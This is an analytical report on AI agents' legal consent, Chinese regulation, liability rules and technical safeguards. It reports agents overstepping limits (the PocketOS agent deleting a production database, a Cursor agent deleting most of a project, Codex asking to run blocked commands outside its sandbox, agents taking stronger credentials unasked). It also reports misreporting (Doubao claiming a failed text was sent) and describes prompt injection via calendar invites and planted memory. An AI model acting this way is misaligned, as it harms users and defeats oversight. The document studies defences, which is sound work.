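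American law addresses this question through statutes against entering a computer "without authorization", and the closest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's social networks in one place, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued and got around Facebook's technical block. The appeals court held that the users' consent was arguably enough until Facebook expressly objected. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

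In March 2026, the judge in Amazon's case granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Later that month, the appeals court suspended the injunction while Perplexity appealed. A preliminary injunction reflects a judge's view of who will probably win, and neither order decided the case.

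The court's comparison is persuasive largely because the visitor carries a shotgun, and a bank has an obvious reason to exclude an armed visitor. A shop has a less clearly good reason to exclude a customer's assistant merely for ignoring the window display. However, the precedent doesn't require the owner to have a good reason, and this is where it favours platforms most. Perplexity's position also has a weakness, because if the agent really has the user's rights, its only reason to pass as an ordinary browser is to stop Amazon from recognising and refusing it. Amazon needs agents to be identifiable so that it can run its fraud controls, but it could also use that identification to exclude a competitor.

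### China's rules: from principles to a licence

Chinese regulators at first watched the dispute, but on 8 May 2026 three of them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. In the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named phone assistants first among the products that had prompted the Opinions, and listed unauthorised actions among their risks.

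The sixth item, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make on its own. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what users have authorised. The item doesn't assign particular decisions to these categories, so it leaves open whether an agent may, for example, accept a shop's terms of sale without asking.

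The sixth item also does not require an agent to obtain the agreement of the app's owner, though another item encourages platforms to adopt fair rules that define the rights of suppliers and users. In May, the official text was therefore closer to ByteDance's position than to Tencent's, perhaps only because its drafters were thinking about a different problem.

The Opinions are guidelines, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them, and did not become enforceable law in July 2026. Their provisions on security and governance set no fines and no July deadline. Many of these provisions tell authorities to study, explore or encourage something, and the stricter measures for sensitive sectors, such as filing, testing and product recalls, depend on other laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions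 rely on companies to assess themselves. In July, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies signed a voluntary pact on how agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

The network access licence was an older and stronger instrument. A phone needs one before it can go on sale in China, so the industry ministry can set conditions for an agent by setting them for the phone. In late August, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which carries Doubao, became the first agent phone to get a licence. Three Honor models and StepFun's STEPX Neo followed on 29 September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). The licences didn't give the agents a right to enter anyone's app, as the list of 151 refusals showed two weeks later.

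On 6 November the ministry published a notice with requirements for phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. 每经网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that before a device gets its licence, the maker must show that the agent works properly with it and undergo an assessment of the risk that criminals will use the device for fraud. Each agent should carry a unique identity code, and the maker has to report major changes. 新华网's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) adds that the maker needs a plan for any upgrade sent to phones already in use, which experts must evaluate before users get the new service. This closes a gap, since a new model sent to an existing phone can change an agent's behaviour more than a new phone would.

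The same notice moves China towards requiring consent from both the user and the app's developer before an agent preinstalled on a phone can operate an app. App stores are to have developers declare, by electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Without such a declaration, an agent may not force access to the app, according to 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要"持证上岗"了* (2026), a reprint of an article from the People's Daily website.

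It has also reversed the protocol's default. Since 14 October, SAEP has treated a developer's silence as permission for Doubao to operate the app, much as Power could rely on its users' consent until Facebook's letter arrived. The notice treats that silence as a refusal. The size of the change depends on what counts as forcing a call. If simulated taps on the screen count, Doubao will have to give up every app whose developer stays silent. A narrower reading would cover only direct requests from one program to another and leave most of SAEP intact. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because Doubao's taps started the dispute.

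The identity code may turn out to matter more than the signature. It could let banks distinguish a customer's agent from malware, provided that the code reaches the app with each action and malware can't copy it. Banks would then lose their best reason for refusing agents altogether, and it would be easier to see which of the other refusals have a different reason.

央视新闻 compares SAEP with the robots protocol, which websites have used since the 1990s to tell search engines which pages not to collect. Like SAEP, the robots protocol began as a voluntary proposal, and it later became a general standard. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says SAEP's main benefits are that it settles objections beforehand and spares an assistant's maker millions of separate negotiations, but he adds that regulators will have to guide it before it can become an industry standard. The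 comparison is limited because an agent enters a private account and can spend the money in it, whereas a search engine collects pages that anyone can read.

### Consent to steps that nobody can foresee

Even where the user's consent is enough, it is hard to say what the user has consented to. Someone who asks for dinner for four without nuts expects the agent to choose a restaurant, pay a normal price and give the courier an address. To fulfil the request, the agent might also start a trial subscription to get free delivery, tell the restaurant which guest has a nut allergy, or read the group chat to find out who is coming, none of which the user mentioned.

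Consent to a goal sensibly covers whatever steps the user would have accepted if asked. Extending it to every step that serves the goal would be too broad. The agent at PocketOS, whose task was to repair a login problem, deleted a production database to do it. But an agent limited to the steps the user named could hardly do anything. The difficulty is that nobody can check in advance what the user would accept without asking.

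Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks cites, would like consent to be updated as the agent's use of data changes, but warns that too many pop-up requests soon stop working. Chinese privacy law, like the European law it was modelled on, also requires a company to state why it collects personal data. Wang argues that a company can't fully do this when an agent works out those purposes as it goes.

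Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposes that the assistant recognise a risky action, stop, and return control to the user. This works best for actions that look the same however the agent reached them, such as payments. It works less well for the trial subscription, which may be a ticked box on an ordinary page.

The user may also not know that the agent can obtain more authority than they gave it. On the day of the ministry's notice, the China Academy of Industrial Internet warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking, which leaves no record of approval. A user who doesn't know that an agent can do this can't have consented to it, even in general terms.

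People can consent more meaningfully to limits on an agent than to the steps it will take. A user who can't predict how an agent will order dinner can still understand that it may spend 200 yuan, tonight, in one delivery app. That limit means the same thing however the agent places the order, and a bank or delivery company could agree to it too. Such limits are much harder to write for information, because an agent that reads a group chat to count the dinner guests also reads everything else on the screen.

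## Injury, property loss and who is liable

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can lose in a given period, but an agent that controls a heater or a lock can hurt someone without spending anything. Software can injure people only indirectly, through a device that carries out its command, a person who relies on a message or order it sent, or a service whose loss puts people in danger.

### From a command to an injury

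Suppose a son asks an agent to cut the electricity bill at his elderly mother's house. The agent turns the heating down to 12 degrees, and the thermostat accepts the command because it comes from the family's account. By morning the mother is dangerously cold, even though no component malfunctioned. A thermostat with a minimum setting of 16 degrees would have prevented the injury, whatever temperature the agent requested. A maximum dose on an infusion pump and a lock that always opens from the inside give the same kind of protection.

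On the evening of 25 February 2026, the owner of a Lynk & Co Z20 was driving on a highway in China when a voice command to turn off the reading lights also switched off the headlights. According to the owner's account, reported by Global Times, attempts to turn them back on failed and the car hit a guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that nobody was injured. According to an earlier article from the same agency, the system interpreted the command as covering all the vehicle's lights, and the car's centralised electronics did not adequately isolate permissions for safety-critical functions.

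The fault affected more than one car. In Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), owners said they had noticed it long before the crash, and a similar command reportedly worked on the Zeekr 001. Industry experts quoted in Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) called for a return to physical backups for safety-related controls.

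The system was probably not an agent. The InsideEVs article *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* calls it a voice assistant, and nothing in the press reports suggests that it observed the result of its command and chose a next step. Lynk & Co apologised and sent out an update that lets drivers turn off the headlights of a moving car only by hand, so the assistant can no longer do it even if it mishears a command. The same restriction would suit an agent.

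The published evidence on smart homes is a demonstration. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how researchers used text planted in a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate household devices, including lights and a window. Gemini read the invitation as part of the user's calendar and passed the commands on through Google Home, so the devices could not detect that a stranger had caused them. Nobody was hurt, and an open window is usually harmless, though the risk is greater in a ground-floor flat at night. Operating a boiler or an oven this way would be more dangerous.

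An agent can also cause an injury through a message. If an agent that answers a care home's mail forwards last month's medication list, a nurse may give the wrong dose. The nurse could notice the error, but has less reason to check after a year of correct lists. The third route is the loss of a service, where the harm depends on timing. The loss of PocketOS's database inconvenienced people collecting rental cars, but the same loss at a pharmacy could leave a patient without medicine on Saturday, and recovering the data on Monday would not undo the harm.

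None of the agent incidents described so far caused a confirmed injury. This may partly be because most agents handle files, code and messages, and many dangerous devices have built-in limits. It also reflects where researchers look, since most of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected came from GitHub, where programmers report lost files. A hospital would report a wrong dose elsewhere, and might record it as the nurse's error if nobody checked whether an agent was involved. The absence of injuries from these collections is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely cause injuries.

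### Money, goods and data

Property losses are much better documented, especially destroyed data. Often the data can be recovered and the loss is the work of recovering it, as it was for Lemkin. Agents have also made unwanted purchases, such as the needlessly expensive cloud database. The most common kind of accident in the incidents that Wang and colleagues selected includes payments to the wrong recipient or in the wrong amount.

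Theft through an agent is less well documented. Few victims of prompt injection have come forward, and nobody has added up what people lost to the malicious skills on ClawHub.

Lost business is the hardest loss to prove. A rental firm can show what it paid staff to rebuild its bookings, but it can only estimate how many customers went to a competitor. Courts are often reluctant to award money for such losses, so the victim may never be compensated for damage an agent caused, even when somebody else was clearly to blame.

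### An agent that pays the wrong supplier

Anna runs a furniture workshop and owes €8,000 to a timber merchant called Nordholz. Her agent, which pays the workshop's invoices, sends the money to Nordholz Transport, a haulier she used last year. Anna still owes the timber merchant. The haulier would normally have to return the money, but it has gone bankrupt, so she looks for somebody else to cover the loss.

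One possible basis for liability is **fault**, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Anna might show that the company selling the agent knew it confused similar names and released it anyway. She would need evidence of what the company knew and did, and the company holds most of it.

Another is **defect**. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and its maker is then liable however careful the maker was. Anna would need evidence about the agent rather than about its developers' conduct. A defect is obvious in a kettle that gives electric shocks, but less obvious in an agent that pays 9,999 invoices correctly and one incorrectly. The company will reply that no software is perfect and that a human bookkeeper makes more mistakes. Courts will have to decide how much reliability people are entitled to expect from an agent.

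The company can also argue that Anna was negligent. If the agent displayed the haulier's name and she approved the payment without reading it, a court may reduce her compensation. If the court holds her 40% responsible, she recovers at most €4,800 of the €8,000.

Finally, there is the **authority** she gave the agent. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and software cannot fill that role. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied this principle to a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI has no legal personality and can't make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's promise did not count as the company's either. It dismissed the user's claim in January 2026, and Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that the judgment is final.

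The ruling doesn't help Anna much, because she set up her agent to pay bills, whereas the chatbot's operator never set it up to promise money. If she allowed the agent to pay any invoice up to €10,000, the payment was within the authority she gave, though against her wishes, and her bank has a good argument that she authorised it. A contract may settle who bears the loss before any of these concepts applies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes.

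### The same payment with a poisoned extension

Now suppose the agent picked the right supplier, but a skill that Anna had installed to read invoices replaced Nordholz's account number with a criminal's. The skill's author is clearly at fault and owes her the money. But the author is probably anonymous and has moved the money, so a judgment against them would be worth little.

Anna's other claims become more complicated. The marketplace may be at fault if it ignored reports about the skill. The agent's maker will argue that its product correctly used the account number it received, and that the defect was in someone else's add-on. She can answer that an agent is unsafe if it lets an invoice reader change payment details without a check. The maker may then ask why she installed a skill from an unknown publisher. She gave the skill permission only to read invoices, but if the product didn't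 distinguish that from permission to redirect money, the bank received the same valid payment order as before.

A malicious extension adds a culprit, but not necessarily one who can pay damages. How much the other parties owe depends on the country, and the newest rules differ most on cases where software has harmed someone but nobody can be proved negligent.

### The European Union: software becomes a product

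The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that European consumers have had a right to compensation for defective products since 1985 and that the EU updated the rules in 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Anyone who supplies an app, plug-in or AI tool commercially can therefore be liable even if they are not at fault, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Manufacturers can also be liable for defective updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the agent's manufacturer, even if it buys the model from somebody else.

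The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only people, not companies, can claim it:

- **Injury.** Death and personal injury count, including medically recognised harm to mental health.
- **Property.** Damage to physical property counts unless the owner used it exclusively for work. The old €500 threshold disappears.
- **Data.** Destroyed or corrupted data count unless the owner used them for professional purposes. If a free backup restores everything, there may be no loss to compensate.

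The list does not include financial loss alone, as ActuIA stresses, so the directive doesn't help Anna with either version of her payment. It also would not have covered the business databases at Replit and PocketOS. It could cover someone whose agent deletes the family photographs, and it would cover the mother in the cold house if a court found the agent or the thermostat defective.

A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a malicious skill exploited a defect in the agent to turn off the heating, the agent's maker would still owe the mother full compensation, although it could try to recover the money from the skill's author. Her own carelessness could reduce the amount. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This matters for language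 models because even their developers often can't explain a particular output.

Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. That protects a hobbyist who publishes a skill, but it may leave a victim without a manufacturer to sue.

A directive takes full effect in a country only once that country has written it into national law, and some countries are late. Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that the government had not submitted a bill to parliament. A person generally can't rely directly on a directive against a private company, so until the law passes, an injured Austrian may have to rely on the older national rules. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as possible.

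The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Some lawmakers now want to bring it back. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. Jahangir adds that recent incidents have extended the debate to harm during testing. Product liability doesn't cover a model that its developer has never placed on the market, so if such a model entered another company's server during a test, that company would need a different legal basis for a claim.

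The parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued for them: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works well for injuries, which the revised directive already covers, but less well for Anna's payment. A charger that burns down a house has plainly failed, while people can reasonably disagree about whether one wrong payment in 10,000 makes an agent defective.

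### California: no defence that the AI acted alone

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

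If Anna worked in California, AB 316 would bar the company that sold her the agent from arguing in its defence that the model had chosen the haulier by itself. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that Anna had approved the payment. In the version with the poisoned skill, it could blame the skill's author. AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, so Anna would still have to prove her claim under existing law.

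The word "used" also covers the agent's user. If her agent orders a delivery to the wrong address and the driver damages a neighbour's wall as a result, the neighbour may sue her, and she can't defend herself by saying the AI acted autonomously either.

Baker Botts, a law firm that advises companies, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Unions supported the bill, while the industry association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The law's practical effect may be small because the argument it forbids was already weak, just as a dog owner usually can't escape liability by saying the dog acted on its own. But the law does save a claimant from having to argue about machine autonomy.

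### China: fault for software, defect for cars

The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), on 7 September. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that this policy document guides courts in applying existing law and is not new legislation, but has considerable practical authority.

Under Article 3, a defendant is liable only if at fault, unless another law expressly provides for liability without fault or presumes fault. To determine fault, judges should consider how and where the AI was used, its autonomy and transparency, its risks, what its developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. They should also consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage. According to Zhao, the court chose fault as the default because heavier liability might discourage innovation while the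 industry is young.

AI in physical products falls under product liability. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026), a law professor's commentary on the opinion, gives self-driving cars as the example. Courts decide whether such a product is defective by considering its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Household robots would presumably count too, although Sun doesn't mention them. Providers of generative AI are liable only if they are at fault, even in medicine and finance, where they must take greater care.

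Sun draws the distinction on the grounds that generative AI mainly produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. That describes a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that turns down a heater also produces only digital commands, but the heater carries them out without any human decision. A phone sold with a built-in agent is even harder to classify, since it is a physical product. Courts will probably have to settle such cases one at a time.

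The opinion is more specific about cars. 每经网's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) reports that victims can claim from the maker or seller if a defect caused the accident. If a defect in a car with driver assistance combined with the driver's own fault, they can claim from both the driver and the maker or seller. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says that each then pays according to responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes a guiding case from February in which the court held that drivers stay liable while using such systems, even if they leave the driver's seat.

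The headlight crash would probably be a fairly easy case under these rules. A car that turns off its headlights on a motorway because someone mentioned the reading lights is less safe than its owner can expect, and the owner seems to have done little wrong. A driver who knew of the fault and used the command anyway would have a weaker claim.

Anna's case would depend on fault, but the opinion could help her prove it. If the company that holds the agent's records refuses to produce them without good reason, a court may accept her version of what they contain. Without this rule, an opaque system would protect its maker, because the person who lost money rarely has the logs.

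Under the opinion, a developer who offers open-source modules free of charge and discloses their functions and security risks may also escape liability, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026) in 人民法院报, the courts' newspaper. Shen explains that such developers earn nothing from the software and can't control what others do with it. This would help an honest developer whose skill is flawed, but not a criminal, who conceals what the skill does.

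### Who can best prevent the loss

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Under this principle, who should pay for an agent's error depends on how often the error occurs and how much it costs.

If an agent makes ten million payments a year for all its users, and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong account at an average loss of €5,000, the expected loss is €0.50 per payment. Checking each payment would cost users €0.25 in time and catch 80% of the errors, saving €0.40. The developer could instead compare every account number with earlier invoices. This would cost €500,000 a year, or €0.05 per payment, and catch 60% of the errors, saving €0.30. The developer's check therefore has the larger net benefit, €0.25 per payment compared with €0.15.

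With the developer's check in place, the expected loss is still €0.20 per payment. A user's check would save only €0.16 of that and cost €0.25, so it isn't worthwhile for an ordinary bill. For a payment ten times as large, it would save €1.60 and be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the question has no single answer. A developer can spread the cost of a precaution over millions of actions, while a user can concentrate on the few that matter most.

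The headlight crash supports the case for holding developers responsible. Lynk & Co changed its cars remotely soon after the crash, whereas owners who had noticed the fault earlier could only work around it. A developer also sees errors from many customers and can recognise a pattern that a single customer would take for bad luck.

But "developer" often means several companies. At PocketOS, the model, the coding tool and the token came from three companies, and none of them had put the token in the file where the agent found it. The deployer, whoever sets up an agent and connects it to real accounts, can often better prevent this kind of loss because it controls the credentials. However, a small firm like Anna's is both deployer and user, and may have no one who understands what a token can do.

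Users know things that nobody else does, such as which Nordholz they meant. The Chinese rule for drivers is based on a similar advantage, since the driver can see the road, but the rule suits agents less well. A driver can watch one car continuously, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions while its user is away, and people buy agents so that they don't have to watch. It is more reasonable to hold users responsible for limits they could have set than for every action they could have observed.

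An extension's author knows its code best, but liability deters mainly honest authors. People who publish free skills might stop if one mistake could ruin them, while criminals already ignore the law. Marketplaces are easier to find than authors and can check new publishers, so making them partly liable would probably prevent more harm than a rule aimed at authors. Too much liability could make marketplaces reject all small publishers.

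Li Jian, a judge at the Supreme People's Court, says that responsibility should match control and the duty of care, according to 新京报's *最高法为AI划红线* (2026). Li was speaking about copyright, but the principle fits agents well. The court's adjudication committee added that companies must not take the profit without the responsibility, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). These principles can conflict. If a company profits from an agent but only the user could have prevented a particular error, the company would be responsible under the second principle but not the first.

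Contracts can defeat either principle. The EU directive prevents manufacturers from excluding liability to injured people, but that protection doesn't cover losses such as Anna's. A company with enough bargaining power can therefore make its customers pay for wrong payments, even if it could have prevented each one for five cents. It then has less reason to spend the five cents, unless customers leave or another law, such as one against unfair contract terms, makes it pay for the losses.

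## Safeguards and what they achieve

Liability gives companies and users a reason to prevent losses, but it does not establish which precautions work. Some safeguards stop a harmful action before it happens, while others limit its reach or make it reversible. Evidence on their effects is patchy, and the results are least encouraging for the most familiar safeguard.

### Asking the user first

In principle, approval requests help against all three risks, because a person can refuse a mistaken deletion, a payment prompted by a planted email, or a message that carries data from one app into another. Answering them takes the user's time, and the agent sits idle whenever the user is away.

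Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

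Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people are probably more careful when theirs are. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start of the session.

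Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check of each action. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so combining both kinds of review would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default on several plans. It gives no overall rate for harmless commands that the check blocks, which matters because a check that refused every command would have caught all 1,053.

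Evidence from real use also suggests that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

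Even an attentive user can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of file damage and leaks. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Approval probably works best when prompts are rare and describe an effect, such as "delete 212 files", rather than a command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

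### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Restricting an agent's permissions works even when the user isn't paying attention and the model has been fooled. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent could write only to the folders that hold programs, the deletion would fail however the insider worded the request.

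Narrow permissions limit the damage from errors, hijacking and malicious extensions. They also preserve some of the isolation between applications, since an agent can't connect apps it has no access to. The Frontier Model Forum recommends particular attention to three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of them is much harder to use for stealing data. For example, an email assistant that can write only to approved recipients can't forward the inbox to a stranger, but it also can't reply to a new customer.

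A credential that expires quickly can be misused only for a short time. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and could not have used it if it had expired. CSA advises organisations to keep credentials in a secure vault that issues short-lived tokens to the agent. Short-lived tokens do little against misuse while they are valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The system also has to check the permission every time the agent acts. If it checks only at the start and reuses the result, an attacker who later takes over a component can use an approval that should have lapsed.

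Goel tested light versions of these measures in the experiment with GPT-5.1 described earlier. Without safeguards, the agent behaved unsafely in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. It did so in every run of two scenarios, including the one in which it could read secrets from its environment. Goel reports that measures such as removing unneeded tools and clearing secrets from the environment substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. Ten runs per scenario is a small sample, but the case for some of these measures hardly depends on statistics, because an agent can't use a shell or read a key that has been removed.

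It is hard to know in advance what access a task will require. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid access rules contributed to the problems in 130 of their reports, because some rules were loose enough to allow damage and others were so tight that users switched the protection off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

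### A separate machine, account or screen

Users can also run the agent where there is little to damage, such as on a spare computer, under a separate user account or in a sandbox. This limits the harm from mistakes and malicious extensions without requiring anyone to judge individual actions. CSA advises individuals not to install the open-source version of OpenClaw on devices that contain sensitive data, and to run it under an account with few privileges.

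An agent needs some of the user's files to do its job, and any file the user copies into the sandbox loses the sandbox's protection. Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, partly because they blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and partly because an agent could still delete or leak files inside them. Of six popular coding agents, three leave the sandbox off by default, and one has no sandbox.

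The other two, Codex and Cursor, turn the sandbox on by default, but if a command fails inside it, they can ask to run the command outside. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex tasks with hidden destructive effects, the sandbox blocked each command, and Codex asked for permission to run the command without the sandbox to finish the task. Protection then depended on another approval prompt, which didn't reveal the hidden effect.

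A sandbox also has to withstand deliberate attempts to escape. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Sandbox escapes and indirect prompt injection were the hardest attacks to stop. The 17% figure covers the default defences as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how much protection a well-configured sandbox or a separate computer would give.

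A virtual screen limits damage only if the apps on it use separate accounts or data. Doubao's agent works on a hidden display but operates the same apps with the same logins. Because the display is hidden, the user can't see deceptive windows such as the fake network error in the Tsinghua tests.

### Snapshots and undo

With a good undo system, an agent can make a mistake without causing a lasting loss. Programmers already use Git for this, but Git tracks only selected files within a project, often leaving out large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

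Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) for agents. It is named after "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run without approvals. YoloFS sits between the agent and the real disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version separately and leaves the original untouched. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the files as if its changes had taken effect, but the changes reach the real disk only if the user accepts them at the end, which the agent can't do itself.

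By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay on record, so the user can still inspect them.

Undo can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS can also block access to a file until the user decides whether to allow it. The block applies whichever command tries to open the file. Filters that look for forbidden commands are easier to evade, because an agent that can't use the standard delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

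Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With it, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, including one where a setup script overwrote the project's settings, but the originals were still intact and the user could have rejected the changes.

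On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the average number of times it needed the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. YoloFS added almost nothing to the time that file operations took. Codex succeeded on routine tasks 100% of the time and also averaged 0.4 interruptions per task.

The designers wrote these tasks and ran the tests themselves. The projects in the damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice, whereas a long session on a real project may change thousands of files. A program answered the permission requests in place of a person, so the tests don't show whether users would have caught the three changes that the agent accepted. The approval data gives some reason to doubt that they would have, although reviewing the actual changes once is probably easier than answering a hundred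 prompts about commands.

YoloFS protects files on the user's own computer, but many of an agent's actions affect other systems. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The list belonged to the gym, so a snapshot of the user's computer would not have restored that customer's place. Changes to someone else's system can be undone only if the owner provides a way to do so, as Railway now does by delaying deletions for 48 hours.

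### Tracking where data came from

Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its origin and limits what data from untrusted sources can do. It targets prompt injection and unwanted flows of information between apps. Unlike training, it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum describes one such design, CaMeL, which converts the user's request into a short program and runs it in an interpreter that records where each value came from. A sentence planted in an email can't add a step to that program, but the email can still supply false data, as in the two-model design described earlier.

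Aura, a phone system that Zou and colleagues designed after their tests of Doubao, labels the user's own instructions as verified and anything from web pages, other apps or the clipboard as tainted. Information that the agent derives from tainted data is also tainted. If the agent tries to use tainted information in a sensitive action, such as a payment, the system stops and asks the user. If the user approves, the system removes the label.

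The label also stays with data in the agent's long-term memory. To show why this matters, Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers tried to plant lasting instructions in an agent's workspace. They succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted ordinary prompt injection. Existing defences had failed to track where the text in sensitive configuration files came from.

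The main drawback of taint tracking is that most useful information comes from outside. Addresses, prices and account numbers are all tainted, so a strict system will constantly ask for approval, while a lenient one will let some attacks through. Language models make this worse because their output may depend on everything they have read, whereas an interpreter can follow a value exactly through ordinary code. After a model reads one email, a cautious system would have to treat everything the model writes as tainted.

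Provenance tracking also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong folder may be using only verified data.

### Structured interfaces in place of the screen

Google's AppFunctions and Apple's App Intents, described earlier, let an agent call an app's functions instead of reading the whole screen, and Microsoft has announced similar support for Windows through the Model Context Protocol. An agent that calls these functions can't press the wrong button, and the app can report clearly whether an action worked. In one Tsinghua test, Doubao tried to send a text from a phone without a SIM card and reported success, although the screen showed that the message had failed.

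However, developers have to build the functions, and an agent can't do anything they leave out. A structured interface doesn't stop prompt injection by itself either, because a function that returns an email also returns any instructions planted in it.

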